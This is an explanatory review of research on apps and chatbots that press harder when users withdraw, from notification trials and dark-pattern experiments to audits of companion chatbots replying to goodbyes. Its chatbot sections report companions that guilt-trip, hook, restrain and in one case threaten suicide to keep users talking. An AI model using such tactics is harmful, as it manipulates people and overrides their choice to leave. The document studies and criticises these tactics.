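The most detailed study is by Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019). They recruited 237 smartphone owners in India and, after a normal week, randomly assigned them to one of four groups for two weeks. One group got notifications as usual, a second got them in hourly batches, a third got them in three daily batches (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), and a fourth got none. Everyone could still open an app to see what was waiting. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, a measure of the usual spread between people, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

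| Outcome, compared with usual notifications | Three batches a day | Hourly batches | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling interrupted | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.74 |
| Inattention | −0.65 | −0.16 (not significant) | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Stress | −0.56 | −0.12 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Anxiety | +0.17 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) | +0.56 |
| Fear of missing notifications | +0.68 | +0.40 (borderline) | +0.53 |

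Getting notifications in three batches a day was good for people overall, though they worried more about missing something. They unlocked their phones 37 times, compared with 57 in the group that got notifications as usual. Turning notifications off entirely brought little relief and raised anxiety, so harm isn't proportional to the number of notifications. The schedule mattered too, since hourly batches changed almost nothing except how interrupted people felt.

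The trial has weaknesses. Fitz and colleagues measured more than twenty outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and they left out the 31% of participants who answered too few surveys. Drop-out was similar across the groups, which makes bias less likely.

A more recent trial was less encouraging. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment (the researchers published their analysis plan in advance) with 205 people, some of whom turned off notifications for a week. Phone logs showed no change in how often or for how long they checked their phones, and the researchers detected no effect on productivity or distraction. People felt that their checking was less habitual, but they feared missing out more.

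If silencing every app for a week doesn't reduce phone use, notifications may affect total use less than their senders suppose. An individual app could still gain use from them. A reminder from a language app, for example, might move ten minutes there from a game. The trial can't detect such a shift, and a company that measures only its own app will count it as pure gain.

A single day without notifications can have a lasting effect on which ones people allow. *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016) describes 30 volunteers who switched off alerts for 24 hours. Afterwards, more than two thirds planned to change how they managed notifications, and over half actually reduced the number they received. The sample is tiny, and people who volunteer for such a study may already have been fed up with notifications. Still, phone users rarely change these settings, so the result suggests a good deal of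 irritation that companies don't see until something prompts people to act on it.

*New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an experiment in which a notification disrupted concentration for about seven seconds. At sixty notifications a day, a typical number according to research that Fitz and colleagues cite, that adds up to about seven minutes. An app that moves from one reminder a day to three adds only 14 seconds. One company's escalation therefore causes little direct disruption, but the total becomes significant if every company does the same. The study Dolan describes also found that the number of notifications and the frequency of checking predicted distraction better than total screen time did.

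### Prompts sent by the toss of a coin

All these trials put each person in one group and keep them there. In a micro-randomised trial, each prompt is randomly sent or withheld, so the same person sometimes gets it and sometimes doesn't. The uplift of a single prompt is the average difference in outcomes between the times it was sent and the times it was withheld, and researchers can follow how it changes from week to week.

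HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, is the standard example. A six-week trial published in 2019 randomly assigned each of 44 inactive adults, up to five times a day, to receive a suggestion to move or not. Over the whole trial, a suggestion added about 35 steps in the next half hour to the average of 253 without one, a 14% increase that fell just short of statistical significance. The increase was 167 steps, or 66%, at the start and shrank over the following weeks. Suggestions to go for a walk worked better than suggestions to break up sitting, which had no detectable effect.

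HeartSteps prompts served a purpose that users shared and had no pleading mascot, yet much of their effect wore off within weeks. A designer might respond by prompting more often, which would speed up the fading if repetition caused it. The trial can't show whether it did, because the number of past prompts rose with time for everyone, and the novelty of the whole app may also have been fading.

In Twitter's test of its planning system, one comparison group received everything up to a daily cap. O'Brien and colleagues ran this unfiltered policy at three cap levels, which gives something close to a dose-response curve.

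| Daily cap | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Raised by one | +22.1% | −14.4% | +0.46% |
| Raised by two | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |

All figures are relative to Twitter's ordinary system. Multiplying the first two columns gives the change in notifications opened, roughly 3% more for 17% more messages. The last two increases in the cap raised volume by eight percentage points but daily users by only 0.09 points. Returns diminish steeply but stay positive, so a company that pays nothing to send notifications has little reason to stop.

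The averages also hide an unfavourable result for escalation. The unfiltered policy produced relatively few extra opens among the two least active of Twitter's six types of user, the people an escalation policy would press hardest. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the unopened messages might drive some of them away.

### Dark patterns as a test of dose

Notification trials vary frequency and little else. For other dimensions of intensity, such as obstacles and emotional pressure, the closest thing to a dose experiment is Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). The two legal scholars offered a dubious identity-theft protection plan to more than 1,700 American adults who had just answered a survey about privacy. Participants believed they would pay with their own money, though nobody charged them.

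People in the control group could accept or decline with one click. In the mild condition, the first screen offered a recommended button for accepting and another labelled "Other options". People who chose "Other options" could decline on the next screen only by stating that they did not want to protect their data. In the aggressive condition, people who kept refusing had to view up to three screens about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown before they could continue. Finally, they had to say whether they were sure they wanted to decline by choosing "No, cancel" or "Yes", which a hurried reader could easily mix up.

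Strahilevitz (2022) reports the acceptance rates two ways in slides prepared for California's privacy regulator. The second version counts everyone who abandoned the experiment as having refused.

| Condition | Accepted, among those who finished | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No dark pattern | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The aggressive version therefore multiplied acceptance by 3.8, or by 3.4 on the stricter count. An article from the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* puts the multiple at more than four, which is slightly too high.

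The two columns differ because some people quit before the end. In the aggressive condition, 42% of finishers equals 37% of starters, so about one person in eight must have quit, while very few quit in the mild condition. People in the aggressive condition also finished in a worse mood, while those in the mild condition did not differ much from the control group. The mood question was on the final screens, so anyone angry enough to quit never answered it, and the measured backlash is probably too small.

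Compared with the mild version, then, the aggressive one gained about 12 sign-ups per hundred people and drove off something like eight more. A company selling to strangers would take that deal. A company whose existing customers walk out would have to ask what each of them was worth, and if a lost customer costs more than one and a half sign-ups, the milder version wins. (The percentages are rounded, so the break-even point is only approximate.)

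The mild version may be the more troubling of the two. It more than doubled acceptance with no visible backlash, so neither the company nor a regulator could have spotted the problem from complaints or drop-outs. Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to it.

Their second experiment tested techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded language had a moderate effect, and messages urging people to act now did not increase acceptance. This suggests that a system with an escalation policy can gain more by making exit harder than by sounding more urgent. As in the first experiment, the price of the plan made no difference to whether people took it once dark patterns were used.

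That replication came from the same team, with a similar invented product. Its results may not generalise to people who are trying to leave, because survey participants have little reason to persist through five screens, whereas someone cancelling a subscription has already decided. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, describe sceptics of regulation who similarly argue that motivated consumers can and will protect themselves. The objection has some force for guilt and urgency, which a determined person can ignore, but less for a trick question, where that person can press the wrong button and believe they have cancelled.

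### Amazon's long way out

Amazon's process for cancelling Prime is a large-scale example of obstructing people who had clearly signalled that they wanted to leave. Joining took one or two clicks. Leaving took longer, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company in June 2023 partly over that difference. Amazon's internal name for the process was Iliad, after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. It showed members reminders of the benefits they would lose, offers of cheaper or different plans, and buttons that abandoned the cancellation.

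Iliad counts as an escalation policy with a single step, because its obstacles appeared only when a member asked to leave. It also escalated on two other dimensions, since its pages contained offers and appeals.

Iliad seems to have worked by the company's measure. Business Insider reported in 2022, from internal documents, that cancellations at one point in 2017 fell by 14% after its launch. Outsiders can't tell how many of the members who stayed had changed their minds, and how many had given up or wrongly thought they had cancelled. A member who forgets to try again pays the same monthly fee as one who decided to stay, so the difference doesn't show up in revenue.

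Amazon simplified the process in April 2023, shortly before the lawsuit. In September 2025, days into a trial, it agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing, including a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. The settlement also required a clear button for declining Prime and a simple way to cancel.

The refunds average about $43 a person, roughly three months of membership. They don't measure the cost of the cancellation pages alone, because the case also covered people whom Amazon had enrolled without proper consent. An A/B test of Iliad in 2017 would have counted the retained members within weeks, but it would have missed the cost of the case, which came eight years later.

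### Why short tests favour escalation

Some harms of pressure appear slowly. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when a social media platform changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. In a long advertising experiment on the radio service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

Suppose that extra notifications raise visits by 2% at once, while irritation builds up slowly and eventually removes c% of visits. If irritation also takes 30 days to reach half its final size, the net effect after t days is

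net effect = 2 − c × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

Two invented values of c show how differently the same early result can end.

| Day | Irritation finally removes 3% | Irritation finally removes 1.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | +1.6% | +1.8% |
| 14 | +1.2% | +1.6% |
| 90 | −0.6% | +0.7% |
| 365 | −1.0% | +0.5% |

The effect in the first column reverses the pattern of Facebook's notifications and turns negative after about seven weeks. The effect in the second fades but never turns negative, as with Pinterest's badges. At two weeks both look like successes, and ordinary noise could easily hide the difference between them. The long-run effect is negative if the slow loss is larger than the immediate gain, and a two-week test measures about a quarter of that loss.

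Other harms are rare, so detecting a change in them takes a much larger sample. A common rule of thumb puts the number of people needed in each group at 16 × p(1 − p)/δ², where p is the average rate of the event and δ the difference to detect. Detecting a rise in daily visits from 10% to 12% of users takes about 3,900 people per group, while detecting the same relative rise in people who switch off notifications, from 1% to 1.2%, takes about 43,500. A team with 5,000 people in each group would find the benefit and truthfully report that it had found no significant harm.

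Short experiments draw heavily on very active users and may leave out anyone who doesn't open the app while the test is running. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, since inactive users may respond quite differently. A test of a new screen or feed can't avoid it, but a test of reminders can, by enrolling people when the message is due rather than when they visit.

The choice of measure can mislead too. One participant in the workshop gave an example of what amounts to an accidental escalation policy. A company notices that people who are active at seven days tend to be active at 60 days, adopts seven-day activity as its target, and starts sending a notification every seven days. Seven-day activity rises, but it had predicted later activity because people were returning by choice, and now they are returning because of the notification. *A State Transition Model for Mobile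 Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) provides a simpler case in its comparison of ways to time notifications over one week. A method based on badge counts would have looked like an improvement to a team that tracked only visits, because it brought people to the notifications page more often than the ordinary system, but it lowered the share of notifications they clicked.

None of this shows that pressure would usually do badly in long tests. Experienced practitioners expect effects to keep the same sign over time, and their view deserves weight because they have seen unpublished experiments. But they also have some incentive to favor the method their companies rely on, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Teams tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, especially harmful ones, so the most aggressive policies are the least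 likely to have a one-year result.

### Comparing levels is different from responding to withdrawal

Nearly all the experiments above vary the level of pressure, but not whether it rises when a user pulls back.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | Did pressure depend on the user pulling back? | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook's fewer notifications | Number and relevance | No | A year |
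| Fitz and colleagues | Timing and delivery | No | Two weeks |
| *Beyond the Buzz* | Notifications on or off | No | One week |
| HeartSteps | Each prompt, at random | No | Six weeks |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Rule for sending | Yes, on notifications ignored in a row | 33 days |
| Luguri and Strahilevitz | Screens after a refusal | Yes, on each refusal | Minutes |

Suppose that, across all users, three reminders a day bring back more people than one. The gain might come entirely from people who like the app and had forgotten it, while the extra reminders drive off those who were ignoring it on purpose. An escalation policy sends extra messages to people who have ignored earlier ones, so it disproportionately reaches the second group. The average for all users would therefore be a poor guide to the policy's effect, and the policy could drive people away overall even if the average showed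 a gain.

Companies have the data to respond better when users withdraw. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the time since a person was last active, and since they last looked at notifications, among the inputs to the models that choose what to send. The system can therefore treat a withdrawing user differently, but the list doesn't show whether it presses harder or eases off.

Of the notification trials, Twitter's comes closest to testing whether pressing harder brings people back, but it compared whole policies that differed in several ways, including the daily cap, so it can't isolate the effect of sending one more message to someone who has ignored five. The dark-pattern experiment did increase pressure after each refusal, but it lasted only minutes and involved strangers and a product they had never asked for. Experiments on how companion chatbots respond to a goodbye also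 start with a real signal that the user is leaving, but they too last only minutes.

In a direct test, researchers would wait until a user had been silent for, say, three days, then randomly assign that user to more pressure, the same pressure or less. If the silence continued, they would randomize again. They would follow everyone for a year, including people who deleted the app, and ask those who came back whether they were glad they had. Large platforms could run this test soon with the tools they already use for thousands of other experiments, but none has published one.

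## What do chatbots do when a user tries to leave?

Users often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, whereas a reminder app can only infer from silence that someone is leaving. The chatbot's next message either accepts the goodbye or resists it. The most systematic study of these replies is by De Freitas and colleagues, who audited six companion apps and then ran three experiments. Evidence about what happens over weeks or months is much thinner and comes mainly from interviews.

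### Two hundred goodbyes on each of six apps

The audit covered PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The researchers expected it not to manipulate users and included it as a contrast.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion chatbot and then sent a randomly chosen goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers recorded the companion's next reply and ended the conversation. They did this 200 times on each app, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that no companion could draw on earlier chats. Only the companions' replies came from real products. No human user was leaving, although the paper's abstract calls these "1,200 real farewells".

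Two of the authors sorted the replies into six tactics and agreed on nearly all of them.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that being left will hurt it | 21.1% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user to answer questions | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will get by staying | 15.5% |
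| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes holding the user back, or refuses permission to go | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to 107% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. The paper's main figure of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31.2%. The paper's closing discussion gives the figure as nearly half, which doesn't match the data. With 200 replies per app, chance could easily explain the gap between Replika and Character.AI, but not the one between PolyBuzz and Chai. Flourish's zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

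The pleading began after only four exchanges, so a long relationship can't have caused it. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to stop them, but one app is weak evidence that Flourish's wellness purpose was the reason.

Chai's chatbots manipulated users least often of the five, which is surprising because its engineers had trained chatbots to prolong conversations. Its models may have changed since the engineers published that work in 2023, but a company's interest in engagement evidently doesn't reliably predict how its chatbot will respond when a user says goodbye.

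The characters may explain part of the difference between apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and users created most of Character.AI's characters. A character written as a possessive boyfriend will probably also act possessively when a user says goodbye. The audit measured each app together with its popular characters, so it can't separate the effects of the company's instructions, the model's training and the character's author. De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the behavior comes from.

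### "One more thing"

The researchers built their own companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4 to test whether these replies keep people talking. In the main experiment, 1,161 people each chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes and then, as instructed, sent one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or with one of five manipulative replies modelled on those in the audit. The researchers left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

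| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Words written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

All figures are averages. Every manipulative reply scored higher than the neutral one on all three measures. The hook had the strongest effect. In it, Jessie accepted the goodbye but mentioned having one more thing to say first.

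The abstract reports that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times, but the averages in the table are 3.60 and 0.23 messages, a ratio of nearly 16. The 14 seems to be only the increase, since the hook added 3.37 messages, which is 14.7 times 0.23. The paper's other multiples, six for words and five for time, are consistent with this, since the full ratios are about seven and six.

Either number looks large because people who got a neutral farewell hardly ever wrote again. In absolute terms, the hook added about three messages and 82 seconds per goodbye. That is a small loss of time for one person, but over a million goodbyes it would add up to almost 23,000 hours.

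Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave, though a dashboard that counts messages would record them as engagement. One participant told the chatbot, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least once more, 50 for each manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the participant restated the wish to go. About 43% answered politely, 31% continued out of curiosity and 15% reacted negatively (a conversation could fall into several categories).

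The result is limited as a guide to ordinary use because a pop-up told participants to say goodbye, and the instructions asked them to wait for Jessie's answer. Someone who is really leaving may close the app before the reply arrives. On the other hand, paid participants had a reason to finish quickly, since they didn't know that the researchers would pay a bonus for extra minutes. The researchers assigned replies at random, so the comparison between replies is sound even if the effect would be larger or smaller on a real app.

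### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty or pleased they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. The researchers ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a reply's effect passes through each feeling. Curiosity helped explain why the hook kept people talking. Anger helped explain why people wrote more messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. This pattern fits a short burst of protest. Guilt and enjoyment did not help explain the effects.

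Enjoyment played no part in why people stayed, which supports the view that these replies are manipulative. If people had stayed because they were having fun, a company could reasonably describe the replies as good entertainment.

Guilt might matter more on a real app. Participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues didn't expect guilt to work that soon. A chatbot that someone has talked to every night for a year is much better placed to make that person feel guilty.

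A second experiment tested whether a longer conversation makes the hook stronger. It assigned 1,160 people, a nationally representative US sample, to chat for 5 or 15 minutes and then receive either the neutral farewell or the hook. The hook worked again, and equally well after short and long chats. Participants who received it rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 50 to 52 after the neutral farewell, while enjoyment was around 57 in every group. Even the longer chat lasted only 15 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about users who have had a companion for months.

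Measured curiosity accounts for a small part of the hook's effect. In the second experiment, it accounted for only 0.25 to 0.30 extra messages per person, less than a tenth of the whole effect if that was about as large as in the first experiment. Politeness may explain the rest. When someone wants to say one more thing, people usually ask what it is, even if they don't care about the answer. The curiosity ratings could also be inaccurate, since people gave them after the conversation and had to recall how they had felt.

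No journal seems to have published the study yet. De Freitas still cited it as a preprint in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), and he presented it in an August 2026 webinar for the HBS AI Institute (2026). The revised abstract for his talks adds the finding that people who perceive manipulative intent respond less to the curiosity hook. If this holds up, the tactic depends partly on users failing to recognise it.

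### What the company risks

After the first experiment, some participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot had been clingy or possessive, and one compared it with a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide. These posts prompted the researchers to study the risks to companies. They showed 1,137 people a short exchange on a fictional app in which a user says goodbye and the companion replies, then asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how they would react as users.

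| Companion's reply | Would consider quitting the app | Would criticise it to others | Company deserves to be sued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 60* | 52* | 20 |
| Emotional neglect | 70* | 62* | 31* |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 74* | 67* | 37* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the neutral reply. The hook, which kept people longest in the main experiment, did not hurt the company on these measures. Emotional neglect kept people for the shortest time and made them far more willing to quit.

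De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation like the hook, but participants in his own experiment did rate it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. This wasn't enough to put them off the app. However, the neutral reply was rather cold ("Okay. That's all for now"), which could have masked a small negative effect of the hook. Participants were also stating their intentions after judging one exchange on an imaginary app, so the results don't show how many real customers would leave.

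Together, the experiments and the audit suggest that the companies had not tuned their replies to goodbyes very carefully. Careful tuning would probably favor the hook, yet hooks made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies, while emotional neglect, the least effective tactic and one of the most damaging to the company, made up 21%. Companions may be imitating the clingy lovers of popular fiction, or learning a general habit of prolonging conversation. But attached users could respond to guilt quite differently from strangers, so the apps' mix of tactics might be more profitable than the experiments suggest.

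### The audit stopped at the first reply

The audit's most important limit for studying escalation is that it recorded only one reply to one goodbye. It therefore shows that apps apply pressure when a user leaves, but not whether the pressure rises if the user insists.

The researchers did not score the four replies before the goodbye, so a companion that pleaded at the end may have been pleading from the start. They also never sent a second goodbye, so the audit can't distinguish a companion that objects once and then says good night from one that objects more strongly each time. It therefore can't show how far an app will escalate or when it will stop.

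In one conversation from the main experiment, the participant tried again to leave after Jessie's scripted plea. Jessie asked "Don't I matter to you at all?" and mentioned a fear of being left alone again, and the participant ended up reassuring the chatbot. But the researchers built Jessie themselves to talk like a companion app, so this shows only that a language model in that role can keep pleading without a script.

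### Months with a companion

Chen and Hiniker studied a much longer period. They interviewed 16 people who had dated a companion chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25, some for more than a year. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, mostly in response to diary prompts about moments such as bedtime conversations.

Three of the participants described being pressured after they showed signs of withdrawing. One was the woman whose Character.AI companion sent notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend. Earlier, when she first mentioned him, its replies were jealous and suspicious, so she began calling him her "boy best friend", which drew a slightly better response. One of the notifications read, "I could be better." The pressure had spread from the chat to her phone's notifications while she was giving her attention to someone else.

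A woman who used Replika decided to delete the app after an exam because she no longer needed the support. When she said goodbye to her companion, the conversation made her second-guess the decision. Chen and Hiniker don't quote what the companion wrote, so readers can't judge whether it pleaded with her or was just affectionate. When she logged back in for the study several years later, it told her it had missed her. It had once encouraged her to go out and talk to people, but added that until then she would always have it.

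The most serious case involved another Character.AI companion. It seemed gentlemanly at first, but later began insulting its user and told her to change out of a dress before a party. When she wanted to break up, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." This frightened her even though she knew the companion wasn't a real person, and she was scared to try another AI relationship afterward.

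By her account, the pressure grew over several months and was greatest when she signaled most clearly that she wanted to leave. That looks like an escalation policy, but the model may instead have been playing its character as written. Another user had based the character on one in a book who has a mental illness. The cause makes little difference to the person receiving the threat, but it matters to the company because an engagement target and a dangerous character need different fixes.

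Other participants described subtler kinds of pressure. One said that her companion on the app BIMOBIMO would angrily block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The arguments used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more. A user of another app, Kindroid, wanted to leave but kept going back because the companions' moving faces seemed so lifelike.

A sample like this can establish that something happens, since a single well-documented suicide threat proves that a product on sale can produce one. Interviews can also cover a relationship from its first weeks to its end, unlike an audit of five-message conversations, and they reveal harms that usage logs don't record, such as a woman changing how she refers to her boyfriend.

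These accounts can't show how common any of this is. Even if the 16 participants had been a random sample, one suicide threat among them would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 30%. The sample was far from random, because the researchers recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached some people because they had posted about their relationships. People who had deleted a companion without difficulty had little reason to volunteer. The women who described the notifications and the deletion shared no chat logs, so both accounts rely on memory, and one describes events from several years earlier.

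Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their evidence supports the claim that companions often hold onto users, but interviews with users can't establish what designers intended. They propose the term *relationship-based deceptive patterns* for interfaces that turn people's urge to form and look after relationships to the product's advantage and against the users' interests. Like Rauh and colleagues' definition of dark patterns, the term doesn't require that anyone intended this effect.

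*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots: A Taxonomy to Inform Better Design* (2026), by researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy organisation, classifies a wider range of these designs. They include data extraction, coercive monetisation and emotional manipulation, such as using a sense of intimacy to prolong engagement. Michal Luria, a co-author who described the work to Karpas, considers any interaction a dark pattern if it nudges the user in a direction "that prioritizes company interest". Pleading with a user who says goodbye is emotional manipulation, and an argument that ends at a paywall is also coercive monetisation. The categories describe kinds of behaviour, so a companion can escalate from a sigh to a threat within a single category.

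### Character.AI's sale

The audit's rates are at least a year and a half old, because the experiments that used its wording began in May 2025. The audited apps may have changed since the audit.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On December 2 it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the bidding for its app, brand and AI models. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, calls the buyer a mystery company. Character.AI values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and reports that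 the deal covers 21 million accounts and that state regulators are pushing back. A Disney company will pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

The sale still needs the court's approval, with a hearing due on December 7 and 8. If it goes through, the new owner will receive adult users' characters and chat histories, but not the accounts of people under 18. Companions draw on chat histories to personalize their appeals to users to stay. The buyer has promised to maintain high standards of safety and privacy, but the announcement does not cover how characters will treat people who want to leave.

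### General-purpose assistants

Companion apps and general assistants overlap more than their marketing suggests. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had their relationship with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek. When one man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. When he left for school, it told him to enjoy his day and asked to hear about it that night, which accepted his departure but gave him a reason to return that evening.

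In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of such behavior, evaluating 26 models from six companies. They assembled 969 opening messages likely to elicit bad social behavior from real messages sent to ChatGPT, some of which they rewrote. A second model judged the replies against nine requirements, such as not flattering users and not posing as a replacement for human relationships.

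The requirement closest to this topic forbids *engagement hooks*, which are tactics that extend the conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, broke it in 36.3% of the relevant checks. Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, did best, and the gap between the best and worst models exceeded 50 percentage points.

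Across all nine requirements, newer models from several companies have improved.

| Model | Released | Share of all checks violated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% |

More capable models don't necessarily behave better, since Grok 4.7 ranks below both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on a general capability index. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason longer before answering made almost no difference. Models did worse in longer conversations. In a separate set of 229 conversations of two to five turns, Grok 4.7 violated 20.1% of the checks and GPT-6 Astra violated 24.0%. These rates were higher partly because each check covered several replies.

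These rates are for difficult cases, because Huang and colleagues kept messages on which earlier models had misbehaved. Grok 4.7's 13.8% rate of rule-breaking therefore does not apply to everyday chats. Verdicts on engagement hooks are also rather unstable. When the researchers slightly reworded messages without changing their meaning, 39% of these verdicts flipped, the highest share for any requirement. Human judges agreed with each other on 95% of possible hooks, but the main AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them on 82.5%, and another, GPT-5.4, on only 57.5%.

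*DarkBench* (2025), by Kran and colleagues, is an earlier benchmark of dark patterns in language models that includes user retention as a category. Huang and colleagues point out that it relies on synthetic prompts, whereas their own prompts began as messages from real users. Synthetic prompts let researchers test exactly the situation they want, but may not resemble how people write when they are lonely or bored.

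*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond over a longer conversation when it is the user who escalates. Another AI model played four people, including a widowed retiree and a computer science student, who began with ordinary requests. Over up to 12 turns, they became more attached to the assistant, more dependent on it, or more inclined to treat it as a person. The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. When the user escalated in all three ways at once, six of the eight models reinforced the relationship significantly more than in ordinary conversations.

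That result comes from the study's main AI judge. A second judge gave the opposite result in 10 of 24 planned comparisons, so Singh and colleagues treat the ranking of the models as more reliable than the size of any effect. Models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies. The researchers suggest that the companies' training choices explain this. If so, the companies could change the behavior.

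This test measures how an assistant responds to a user who is growing attached to it, whereas an escalation policy applies when a user tries to leave. A model could fail the test by returning every declaration of affection and still accept a goodbye. The scoring counts distress at the end of a session as one sign of a problem, but only as part of a broader category.

EUDAIMONIA doesn't test goodbyes either, and it leaves out notifications and time limits, although the design code behind it covers both. To compare current assistants fairly with the companion apps, researchers would need to send them the same farewells and repeat them after each reply. They shouldn't assume the result, because a model that Meta experimentally trained on users' heart reactions became too quick to say goodbye.

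*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tests chatbots available in September 2026 with a scripted user who has expressed suicidal thoughts, declines a referral to help and changes the subject. The researchers record whether the chatbot persists and whether it offers the referral again. A similar script could measure how an assistant responds to repeated goodbyes, but the scoring would need to differ, because repeating an offer of help to someone at risk may be good care, unlike repeating a plea to stay and chat.

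## When, if ever, may an assistant press harder?

A person who ignores reminders, says goodbye or mutes an app has usually given some evidence of wanting less contact. The main argument against escalation policies is that they respond to this evidence with more or sharper contact, and that they reverse the usual effect of a refusal. A refusal between people normally limits what the other person may do next, but under an escalation policy it triggers the next step, so the user can keep the pressure low only by complying.

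The point about refusal holds even if the provider is right about what would be good for the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), a survey of the philosophical debate, mentions someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This is too much influence, even though it doesn't seem to be manipulation. An app could do the same with polite, true reminders.

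### How much does silence prove?

The argument against pressing harder is weakest when the assistant knows only that the user has been inactive. A learner who hasn't opened a language app since Sunday may have forgotten about it, in which case a reminder would help.

Each unanswered reminder makes it more likely that a learner has lost interest. Suppose that of 100 learners who have gone quiet, 70 are forgetful or busy and 30 have lost interest. Those who are forgetful or busy ignore any given reminder half the time, while those who have lost interest ignore it 95% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a learner has lost interest after each unanswered reminder.

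| Reminders ignored in a row | Chance that the learner has lost interest |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 85% |

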